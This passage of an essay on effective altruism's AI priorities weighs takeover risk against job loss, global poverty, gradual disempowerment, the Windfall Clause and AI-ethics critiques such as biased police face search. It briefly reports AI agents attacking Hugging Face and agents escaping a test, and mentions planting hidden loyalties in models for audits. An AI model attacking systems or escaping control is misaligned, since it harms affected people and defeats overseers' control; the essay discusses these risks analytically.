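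MacAskill gave an example less favourable to his own side, in which there is a 90% chance of AI takeover and other problems would destroy half of the future's value. The expected value of the future is then 5% of what it could be. Eliminating the risk of takeover raises it to 50%, while halving both dangers raises it to only about 41%, though he still thought halving both would be easier. He didn't work out which danger should be tackled first. The second column below uses his example, and the third replaces 90% with 10%, the top of the range he gives for his own estimate of takeover risk.

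| Action | Value if takeover risk is 90% | Value if takeover risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 45% |
| Halve the takeover risk | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Halve the other losses | 7.5% | 67.5% |

If the two tasks are equally hard, someone who agrees with Yudkowsky should start with takeover, and someone who agrees with MacAskill should start with the other problems. Much of the disagreement about priorities therefore comes from the older disagreement about how likely an AI takeover is. The rest is about whether anyone can do much about the other problems now, and RobertM doubts that they can.

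Wei Dai doubts it too, for a different reason. He thinks at least one of these problems can't be solved in time without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades. Concentrated power may be a natural result of economies that run on AI, and defending people against manipulation may require philosophical progress that nobody knows how to speed up. He fears that a new movement would attract people whose jobs and reputations depended on believing they had good solutions, and that these people would make a pause harder to achieve.

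MacAskill, who favours slowing down once AI reaches roughly human level, answered that short delays are worth more than Wei Dai allows. He thinks stretching the period of fastest AI progress from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. Wei Dai replied that this may not hold if people have to solve several problems at once. To put his example in numbers, suppose people have an even chance of solving one problem without a pause, and each decade of pause halves the chance of failure. The first decade raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, and the second raises it only to 87.5%. With four such problems, the chance of solving them all is 6% without a pause, only 8% after one year, 32% after a decade and 59% after two decades, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first.

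The example assumes that failing at one problem ruins everything. That may be true of a permanent dictatorship, but it is much less plausible for persuasion, where partial success would still leave people better informed. MacAskill's approach, which counts any reduction in expected harm, fits such problems better. But he has a weaker answer to Michael Dickens, who asked in April 2026 why preparing for a pause was not near the top of the list. A pause would need an international agreement and ways to track computer chips, and by MacAskill's standards that work looks important and neglected.

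The reader called cb made a more practical objection, that subjects such as AI character might be as important as AI safety but were much harder to work on. New fields have few mentors and little feedback, so an early mistake can mislead everyone who comes later. The evidence on persuasion supports part of this worry, because a donor who relied only on survey experiments might have overestimated the danger from secretly biased chatbots. It also shows that careful research can correct such a mistake. No one can test a coup in the same way, but security researchers can plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether auditors find it.

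These fields also have too few people and organisations for funders to support. Eli Rose, who works on field-building grants at what is now Coefficient Giving, wrote in October 2025 that his team was open to funding more of the areas on MacAskill's list than it received applications for. MacAskill expected most interested people to follow other careers first and switch later. He compared the state of these fields to that of work on AI takeover and biological risk in about 2014.

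## The case for attending to jobs and the global poor

About half of people worry about losing their job to AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, a careers article from June 2025. Effective altruists have known about this danger for as long as they have funded work on AI, but for most of that time they gave it little attention. Those who want to give it more have two main reasons. AI could close off the route by which poor countries have grown richer, and people whose work is no longer needed may also lose their influence.

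### Why job loss ranked low

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, its leader, Karnofsky, sorted the dangers into misuse, accidents and "other risks", and put job loss in the last group. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he accepted that automation could worsen inequality and leave many people with poorer job options. But he expected this to happen gradually, which would give society time to respond. He thought job loss was somewhat less neglected than misuse or accidents, and less likely to become a global catastrophe. He called the ranking tentative and said it "could easily change".

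Donors can also do little directly about unemployment. If Coefficient Giving divided the $1 billion it expects to spend on AI safety this year among America's roughly three million truck drivers, each would get about $330. Only governments can replace lost wages on that scale, so donors have to hope that research or advice will change what governments do.

Karnofsky later made a more ambitious argument in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*. If AI took over truck driving, he wrote, the drivers would find other work, as people have through centuries of automation. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at almost every task anyone would pay for, including caring for people and intricate manual work. AI that could do all that would be close to AI that could do everything a successful scientist does. It might even arrive after the AI scientist,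 since a scientist's work needs less dexterity. By the time lasting mass unemployment arrived, people might therefore have "bigger things to worry about".

This is a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment will come long before the other dangers, but a less convincing reason to ignore job loss, because people can suffer badly without being permanently unemployable. Karnofsky discussed temporary displacement in a few lines, treating it as ordinary turnover in a modern economy. Some members also answer that mass job loss is much more likely than extinction, and that a country in an economic depression would be worse at handling every other danger from AI.

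80,000 Hours still takes roughly Karnofsky's view. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, calls widespread unemployment "a serious possibility" with severe consequences, but says focusing on it misses "an even bigger story", the transformation of society by machines that can do most human work. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* announced broader coverage of problems that could follow from AGI. The main addition was a profile on using AI to grab power. Unemployment is not among the problems now featured in 80,000 Hours' website menu.

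### Why wages could rise before they fall

80,000 Hours has written much more about what job loss means for its readers' own careers. *How not to lose your job to AI* begins with cash machines, which spread through American banks in the 1990s. The number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. Then customers moved to online banking, and teller employment has fallen since its peak in 2008.

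Epoch AI has modeled how the same pattern could affect the whole economy. Under the model's default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold and then collapse in the late 2030s, when AI takes over the last tasks that need people. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely.

A simplified example shows why the last 1% matters. Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally large tasks, all needed in fixed proportions. If AI does 99 of them cheaply and in unlimited quantities, every worker can move to the remaining one. That task then gets 100 times as much labour as before, so total output can grow a hundredfold, and workers can command high wages because nothing gets made without them. Once AI can do the last task too, no employer has to pay a person more than the machine costs.

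In practice, not all workers can change jobs that easily. Epoch estimates that about a third of work tasks can be done remotely, and that automating all of them would multiply economic output by between two and ten. Wages for the other tasks would probably rise by a similar factor. That would help an electrician much more than a translator who is too old to retrain, so average wages could rise sharply even while many people's wages fell.

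In the article, 80,000 Hours advises readers to learn skills that AI will make more valuable, such as managing people, dealing with government, skilled physical work and, above all, using AI to solve real problems. It warns against long training and routine office work, and suggests saving more. It says it is advising individuals, not telling society how to respond. The advice is most useful to people who can choose between careers, which most of the world's poor can't.

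### What has happened to jobs so far

The best American evidence since the article supports its guess that entry-level office jobs would struggle. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025.

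The 19% is a relative difference between two groups, so it doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If employment had grown by 10% in the less-exposed group, it would have fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations. If it had grown by 25% in the less-exposed group, it would have risen slightly in the exposed occupations. Some young people who would once have become programmers may also have found other work.

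Other researchers have found similar effects, starting in 2022, on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, and interest rates were already rising fast, so AI may not explain all of the decline.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare young workers with other young workers, so a slump that hit all of them equally would not produce the gap they found. So far, the evidence fits Karnofsky's expectation of gradual change better than it fits a sudden collapse, but all of it comes from rich countries.

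### A missing rung on the ladder

Countries have usually escaped poverty by moving people from farming into work that foreigners will pay for, first in factories and later often in services. South Korea made much of this transition in a single generation. A poor country's one big advantage at the start is that its workers cost less, and it loses that advantage if a machine can do the same work for even less.

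Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for grant proposals, describes how AI could remove "a rung of the canonical development ladder". Companies that automate their factories have less reason to build them abroad, so production could move back to rich countries and foreign investment could dry up. AI could also take over call centres and outsourced software work. The large numbers of young people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would normally help growth, but they could become a burden if there is no work for them. Governments would then collect less tax on wages and have less to spend on clinics and welfare, just as more people needed them.

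The rise in wages that Epoch's model predicts might not help the global poor much. An electrician in Chicago benefits when automation makes the neighbours richer, but a call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to the same automation lives far from the new wealth. Taxes could spread the gains within the United States, but the American government answers to American voters and has less reason to share the gains with workers abroad.

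The same call for proposals describes a more hopeful future in which AI brings explosive growth and makes it technically possible to end global poverty quickly. AI might also compress decades of medical progress into a few years. Poor countries could share in the growth and the medical advances, or they could wait years for treatments that nobody had tested or approved there. Coefficient Giving doesn't claim to know which scenario will happen, and says they could overlap.

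Nobody has good data on how far this has gone. Coefficient's suggested projects include a quarterly survey of workers in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation, and a map of which occupations in poor countries are vulnerable to AI. The map is needed because existing methods were designed for the United States. Without such basic data, the case for concern currently rests on economic reasoning. The gaps also suggest that the problem is neglected, even though economists in rich countries study automation intensively.

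### From losing work to losing power

The second argument applies to people everywhere. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies need staff and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote, because a ruler who lets them starve or drives them away ends up poorer and weaker. If AI does the work, rulers and companies lose a strong practical reason to look after people.

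*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, develops this into an account of how humanity could lose control without any plot by a machine or a dictator. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments roughly serve human interests in part because they depend on people's votes, spending and labour. As institutions replace people with AI, that dependence weakens. Changes in one area can then spread to others, since rich organisations influence politics, and both shape culture. People may eventually be unable to regain their influence, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe.

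80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* explains why people might go along with this. A bank that lets AI trade does better than its rivals, so the rivals copy it. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price plunges because the systems had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand the software running public services well enough to change it. Each decision makes sense for whoever makes it. The AI systems follow instructions throughout, but the instructions aim at things like profit or popularity, which can come to differ from what is good for people.

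Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, isn't convinced that everyone would lose power if AI systems did what people intend. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that people will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. He therefore expects wealth and power to end up with a small number of people. He also struggles to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. He thinks everyone losing power in this way is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

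The paper's defenders replied that ownership is only as good as the state that enforces it. Someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but someone who lives entirely on savings might. They also mentioned the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although he has little say in how it is spent. A reader objected that Parliament had beheaded one British king and driven out another, so the kings had not lost their power by quietly letting it slip.

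Davidson has the stronger argument in this exchange about whether the people at the top would lose control. The defenders' examples show that people can keep formal power while losing real control, but not that a few well-informed leaders would let this happen. His alternative is hardly reassuring for everyone else. He says that only "a small fraction" of people would live on large incomes from capital, and he agrees that states could stop caring about citizens whose labour they don't need. A family in rural Bihar that owns a small plot and a phone would not benefit just because humans still owned the robots.

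Davidson's other objection is that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will have time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it, whereas a coup may be impossible to reverse once it begins. That makes sense for someone choosing between the two. But people negotiate best while others still need them, so a policy such as a tax on AI profits would be easier to win before workers lose their leverage. Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the argument about gradual disempowerment, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, many companies compete to sell flattering, slightly misaligned AI to people who don't want to hear the truth about it.

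Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences and a critic from outside the movement, doubts that people would be so passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, political movements and changes of mind that could slow or reverse the trend. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

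History largely supports him, since industrialisation produced trade unions and labour parties as well as factories. But resistance works best for people who can hurt the decision-makers or vote them out. American programmers can lobby Congress, but workers in Bangladesh or Kenya have no comparable influence over an American company that decides to stop outsourcing to them.

80,000 Hours calls gradual disempowerment an "emerging priority" and says it feels "very uncertain" about how likely its various scenarios are. Its profile lists several reasons the problem might not be pressing: AI might help solve it, good solutions might not exist, or a future run by benevolent machines might turn out well. For now, 80,000 Hours mainly recommends more research, which is reasonable because even sympathetic readers disagree about what the danger is.

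### What the movement spends

Coefficient Giving announced its call for proposals in June 2026. Deena Mousa, a programme officer there, wrote on the EA Forum that global health philanthropy had "historically assumed relative continuity with the past". Coefficient expects to give between $10 million and $30 million, mostly in grants of up to two years. It is particularly interested in starting new organisations and attracting people new to the subject. Besides the map and the survey, it suggests research on how poor countries could raise taxes as wages shrink, and a team working inside a government to redesign cash payments for people who lose work to AI.

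That is 1–3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year, and the same share of what it plans to give to GiveWell's recommendations. Its grant to Resolution, the new alignment organisation, is at least five times as large as the whole programme. Even if the programme spends $30 million, only part of that will go to jobs, because the call also covers drug trials, medical regulation and mobile internet access.

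Other grants support some related work. Epoch AI is one of Coefficient's largest grantees, though economic modelling is only part of its work. 80,000 Hours lists Forethought and Rethink Priorities among the places where someone could study gradual disempowerment. No published figures show how much these organisations spend specifically on jobs or poor countries, but the amount would have to be very large to bring the total anywhere near the AI safety budget.

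A small budget may be right at this stage. The call excludes catastrophic risks, which Coefficient funds separately, and applicants must answer the usual global health questions about who benefits, by how much and at what cost. Those questions are hard to answer for a survey of call-centre workers. A $1 million grant could instead buy enough bednets to save about 180 children, at GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life. To do as much good, the survey would have to change what some government or large donor does. It could easily do that if it gave a country of 200 million people a few years' warning, but it could just as easily go unused.

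### Sharing the gains

If AI makes a few companies extraordinarily rich, the most direct remedy is to share the money. Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* with a "common good principle", that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. He also first proposed what became the Windfall Clause, according to the EA Forum's page *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Under the clause, an AI company would promise in advance to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits from transformative AI.

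The timing is clever because a company should be most willing to sign when success still looks remote. Suppose a company promises half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. If its directors see a one-in-a-thousand chance of making $2 trillion in some future year, the expected cost of the promise for that year is $500 million. If the chance rises to one in ten, the expected cost rises to $50 billion. If the company did make $2 trillion, it would donate $500 billion, enough to give the world's poorest billion people $500 each.

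The Clause also addressed what would happen if everyone survived, a question that most effective altruists working on AI had neglected. Its supporters argued that a future in which advanced AI benefited only a small part of humanity would still fall far short of what was possible. In a 2019 talk on the Clause, O'Keefe said the project aimed to distribute the gains "optimally" but did not try to settle the deep moral questions about what that meant.

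The proposal had a possible route into the industry, because the paper listed an OpenAI email address for O'Keefe, its lead author. Yet no leading AI company appears to have adopted it, and the EA Forum's page still described it as a "proposed mechanism" in May 2025. Companies have probably missed the cheapest time to sign, because their revenues are now growing so fast. Because the promise is voluntary, companies that refuse to sign also keep more money to invest than those that do. And a company rich enough to owe hundreds of billions of dollars could afford a long fight over whether it had to pay.

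The OpenAI Foundation may be the closest existing arrangement to a company's promise to give a fixed part of its profits to people around the world. The foundation's stake in OpenAI will make it richer if the company does well, but owning shares isn't such a promise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue from AI. Companies couldn't decline to pay these, but each government would collect them for its own citizens.

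Coefficient's 2026 funding call suggests designing a global institution, run jointly by governments and private bodies, that would make sure AI's benefits reach the poor. The grant would pay for the legal and political groundwork, but someone else would have to persuade AI companies or their governments to fund the institution.

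## The AI ethics critique: fairness and present harms

People who work in AI ethics tend to start from harms like that of someone whom the police suspect because software matched the wrong face. An institution that shared AI's profits with the poor would do little for that person. AI ethicists ask who is harmed by an AI system's mistakes, and whether those people had any say in its use. Some also think effective altruism has made such harms harder to fix.

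### How a police face search treats different groups

British police can search the Police National Database with a photograph of an unknown suspect. Software compares this "probe" image with more than 19 million custody photographs and scores how similar the faces are. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), which tested the software for bias, says the user can set how many top matches a search returns and the lowest score that counts as a match.

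A low threshold finds more of the people who really are in the database, but it also brings up more strangers who happen to look similar. If the suspect isn't in the database, the search should return nobody. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return somebody anyway. News coverage in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, gives the laboratory's results at a lower threshold:

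| Person in the probe image | False positive rate | Searches with a false match, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men only | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women only | 9.9% | 990 |

The average rate for Black people is 5.5% only if slightly more than half the Black faces in the test were women's. If police search for nine Black men for every Black woman, the average in practice would be nearer 1.4%. That is still far above the white rate in the test, and the rate for Black women would still be almost one in ten.

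A false match endangers the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, who will often belong to the same group as the suspect. Officers are supposed to look for other evidence before making an arrest, but in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the software. Police had also kept custody images they should have deleted, so a search could bring up people who should no longer have been in the database.

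Officials had known about the bias for more than a year before they admitted it in December 2025. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, because the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had regular contact with the Home Office but heard nothing about the bias. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

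The Home Office replied that it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Almost a year later, the inspectors still found that the system was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They may have been describing the old algorithm, since the new one may not have been in use yet. A week before the inspectors' report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

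### The argument from justice

A simple cost-benefit analysis might justify what the police did. The Home Office says facial recognition helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, and the inspectors found few cases in which officers acted wrongly because of it. Someone who puts justice first would answer that adding up the benefits and harms is the wrong test. The forces got more leads by accepting errors that fell mostly on Black and Asian people, who had not agreed to this and didn't know about it.

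Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety to a difference in values. They think safety research mainly expresses utilitarian values, which favour the greatest benefit to the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics research gives more weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Still, they warn against treating the two as opposing camps with fixed beliefs.

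In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that many injustices are invisible to anyone who doesn't know the history of the institutions that cause them. A false match means something different to people whom the police have often stopped without good reason. A calculation that records only the number of errors and their average harm would leave out that difference.

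This position also has a practical advantage. The laboratory can repeat its test after the software is changed, and everyone can see whether the gap has closed, but nobody can check the chance of human extinction this way.

### Gebru, Torres and "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru drew on these concerns to attack effective altruism. She had studied bias in commercial face-analysis software, and left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She then founded DAIR, a research institute that, according to TIME, investigates the AI industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South.

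A month after FTX went bankrupt, Gebru (2022) published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in *WIRED*. She described the movement as "overwhelmingly white male" and alarmingly influential. She argued that it was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

The next year Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hope to improve human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists also hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect and welcome machines that surpass people.

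In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to save space. They were writing a paper about the people who shaped the pursuit of AGI and had to keep listing the overlapping movements each person belonged to. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

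The paper, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, makes a mainly historical argument. Early eugenicists wanted to change the population by influencing who had children. Some then wondered why they should only improve humanity when they might go beyond it. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. From the 1970s, genetic engineering seemed to offer a faster method that people could choose for themselves, and modern transhumanism developed around such technologies. One of its enthusiasts, Ben Goertzel, helped popularise the term AGI in a 2007 book and hoped to create minds that were no longer human.

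DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that racism, sexism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. As evidence, Torres points to leading longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, an American writer known for disputed claims about race and intelligence. Torres also mentions a 1980s book in which Peter Singer defended ending the lives of some disabled babies.

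Transhumanism and worry about existential risk are linked. As Crary notes, when Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he had in mind threats to humanity's potential to become posthuman. But an idea's origins don't show what its later supporters believe. Effective altruism also grew out of Singer's argument that we should help distant strangers, and GiveWell has directed large sums to children in some of the world's poorest countries, a cause that someone who ranked lives by race or class is unlikely to have chosen.

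The last step, from attitudes to harmful systems, is the weakest. The face-matching software that the laboratory tested came from Cognitec, a company that specializes in face recognition and isn't trying to build AGI. The same bias could have appeared without transhumanism, which also isn't needed to explain why police liked a tool that gave them more suspects.

### Do the seven movements belong together?

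In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that the acronym can help an outsider. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

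Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes another critic, the philosopher Seth Lazar, who calls Torres's idea "highly polemical" and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that this is "in the eye of the beholder", and that arguments between people who want to race ahead and people who fear extinction are disagreements within the same group.

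The comparison with a family is useful in a history of ideas, but it is a poor guide to policy. Brennan tells Religion News Service about going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Knowing that both sides read the same science fiction does little to help a government decide whether to speed up AI development or halt it.

### Are the dangers speculative?

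AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, makes a more careful case that doesn't rely on arguments about eugenics. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to what it calls false precision. The laboratory measured the error rates for the police search by counting errors over many trials, whereas the 25% chance of existential catastrophe from February's poll of leaders summarises opinions about something that has never happened.

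They are right about that, and the effect of any single grant is even harder to measure. But dropping the numbers wouldn't remove the uncertainty. A government still has to decide how strictly to regulate a new technology before anyone has seen it fail many times, and other people can at least argue with an explicit guess.

Loi and her colleagues also object to determinism. They argue that if everyone assumes superintelligence is coming, people ask how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. This criticism fits company leaders such as Sam Altman, whom they quote, much better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants governments to prevent superintelligence.

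Crary doubts that today's language models will lead to AGI. She argues that real agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and that nobody has shown why these models should acquire that ability. Yet the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need that kind of reflection to break into a real company. A machine that pursues a goal effectively can be dangerous even if it isn't an agent in Crary's sense. The charge of speculation was much stronger when Gebru published her essay in 2022, although it is still a fair objection to precise forecasts of a takeover.

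### Does the philosophy discount people now alive?

Torres argues that for longtermists the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be that trillions of future people would never exist, rather than the deaths of 8 billion living ones. If so, almost any harm to the living could seem justified to prevent it. Loi and colleagues make the same point with arithmetic, arguing that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by nearly endless generations, outweighs any present injustice.

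Brennan answers that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they care about the year 3000. Hardly anyone in the field has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Brennan adds that the movement's large funders support both present and future people, and that what helps people now usually helps later generations too.

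Many people who work on AI safety aren't longtermists, though no reliable count exists. Even effective altruists were split over longtermism in the 2022 survey. The field's technical work doesn't presuppose it either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which helped set the field's research agenda, was about unintended harm from badly designed "real-world AI systems".

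This reply works better against Torres than against the argument from justice. Even if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, a tiny reduction in the danger to all of them can outweigh a serious wrong to a few thousand. Loi and her colleagues object to this kind of trade-off because they think benefits elsewhere can't simply cancel a violation of someone's basic rights.

But concern for justice can also be a reason to worry about catastrophe. If a company takes even a 1% chance of killing everyone in order to build a profitable product, it imposes that risk on people in Kenya and Bangladesh who never agreed to it and may get little of the profit. Someone could object to that for the same reason they object to the police search, without counting how many lives are at stake.

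The two sides also overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Loi and her colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with existential threats. They say that because such chains are hard to model, longtermists neglect them. William MacAskill's list of new causes, published a month after their paper, included preserving democracy.

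### Is the community too narrow?

Gebru's description of the movement is roughly right, though "overwhelmingly" is a slight overstatement. The 2024 EA Survey's figures imply that white men made up between 44% and 69% of respondents. Some critics whom Bristow and colleagues cite go further and suspect that elites worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would also affect them.

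A group's experience affects which problems it notices. Someone whom face recognition nearly always identifies correctly has little reason to ask how well it works on other people. Effective altruists try to be impartial by giving strangers' interests equal weight, but this helps only with interests they know about. Still, who holds a belief doesn't make it false, and a white man's argument about misaligned machines deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

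Narrowness is therefore a better reason to bring in other people than to drop the work on catastrophic risk. This argument applies especially to grantmaking, because a few advisers in a small field judge which problems deserve money.

### Did the movement's money help start the race?

Gebru says AI companies such as Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, who then warned about the race those companies were in. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service. This is evidence that warnings about AI helped inspire people to build it, regardless of what effect the funding had.

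The race to build AGI might have happened without effective altruism. DeepMind set out to build AGI in 2010, and large technology companies had commercial reasons to follow. Effective altruists who funded AI companies could also argue that it was better for cautious people to be at the front. But in arguing this they concede that they joined the race, so their defence depends on whether the companies they funded have been more careful than others.

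Loi and her colleagues similarly argue that longtermism suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their profits. This is true of some safety research, which a company can advertise while ignoring complaints about bias. But proposals to halt the development of more powerful AI would threaten those profits far more than an audit of hiring software would.

### What effective altruists think about fairness

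Some effective altruists work on fairness, or see biased software as an early and fairly mild form of misalignment. Nobody knows how many, because the 2024 survey asked only about "AI risks". The comparison is reasonable, because a system trained to match faces, for example, can learn to do so badly for some groups without its developers intending it. Tools that show how a model reaches its answers could help detect discrimination as well as deception.

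Bristow and colleagues warn that "misalignment" can become a euphemism when a biased decision leaves someone without a job or with a criminal record. The word also fits the police case poorly. The bias may have begun as an accident, but it became a choice once the forces knew about it and lobbied for the less accurate version. Better alignment would not have helped, since the software was already doing what its users asked.

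Other effective altruists leave fairness work to others because they think it is already better funded than work on catastrophic risk. This is hard to test because the money for fairness is scattered among universities, charities, regulators and companies, and there is no good total. Manifund's figures imply that the AI safety donors on its list gave about $570 million in 2025 and will give more than $1.8 billion in 2026. Fairness work would need extraordinary foundation support to match that.

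The claim is more plausible if it includes public money. In the police case alone, the British government paid for laboratory tests, a replacement algorithm and an inspection, none of which would appear in a list of charitable grants. But governments and companies also spend money on preventing catastrophic risks. "Better funded" may have been a fair guess when AI safety had only a handful of donors, but the claim now needs figures to support it.

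The second reason for leaving fairness aside is that it is a smaller problem. Suppose biased AI deprives 100 million people of the equivalent of 1% of a year of healthy life every year. That is a million healthy years lost annually, or about 20,000 deaths if each death means 50 lost years. Over two decades, that adds up to 400,000 deaths. A 5% chance of extinction in the same period means 400 million expected deaths, a thousand times as many. If the chance is one in 10,000, expected deaths fall to 800,000, only twice as many as from biased AI.

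So fairness is probably the smaller problem for anyone who takes the higher estimates of extinction risk seriously and measures harm in this way. But an extra dollar spent on fairness isn't necessarily less useful, because importance is only one of three factors in the movement's own formula, and fairness may do well on tractability. A campaign to correct one police algorithm has a clear target and a test of whether it worked, while much of AI safety still lacks that kind of feedback.

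### Should AI safety cover all harm from AI?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the division between fairness and safety is a mistake. They propose a definition, the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This definition covers bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as terrorism and rogue machines.

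Many researchers would say they already agree, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides what they do. They argue that in practice the field often treats catastrophic risks from future systems as its real subject, and bias or privacy as marginal. They also criticise the habit of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

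They ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They don't claim to have discovered what the term really means. The answer matters in practice because the boundaries of a field influence which research gets funded and whom politicians consult as experts. On their definition, a hearing on AI safety should include people who study discrimination in policing as well as people who study loss of control.

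The definition would affect how effective altruists compare projects more than it would determine which ones they choose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge efforts to reduce harm on their merits, which is also the aim of cause prioritisation. Coefficient Giving could adopt their definition and still spend most of its AI budget on catastrophic risk. But it would have to compare a fairness project with an alignment project on cost and likely benefit, and couldn't reject the fairness project merely for falling outside AI safety. The EA Survey could also include separate questions about bias, misuse and loss of control.

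Under a wide definition of safety, a company that blocks offensive language in its chatbot could advertise a large "safety" budget while doing almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. Donors would need to ask which harm a project reduces, and by how much. The definition also depends on researchers' aims, so it would include work meant to prevent harm even if Gebru believes that work is making matters worse.

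Some policies would serve both groups even if they don't agree on definitions. Bristow and colleagues find that both want stronger regulation and believe technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously enough. A legal duty to report serious known faults to a regulator, for example, would serve both. It would have required officials to tell the ICO about the biased face search more than a year earlier, and it could also require an AI company to report that its agents had escaped from a test.

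## Does warning of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

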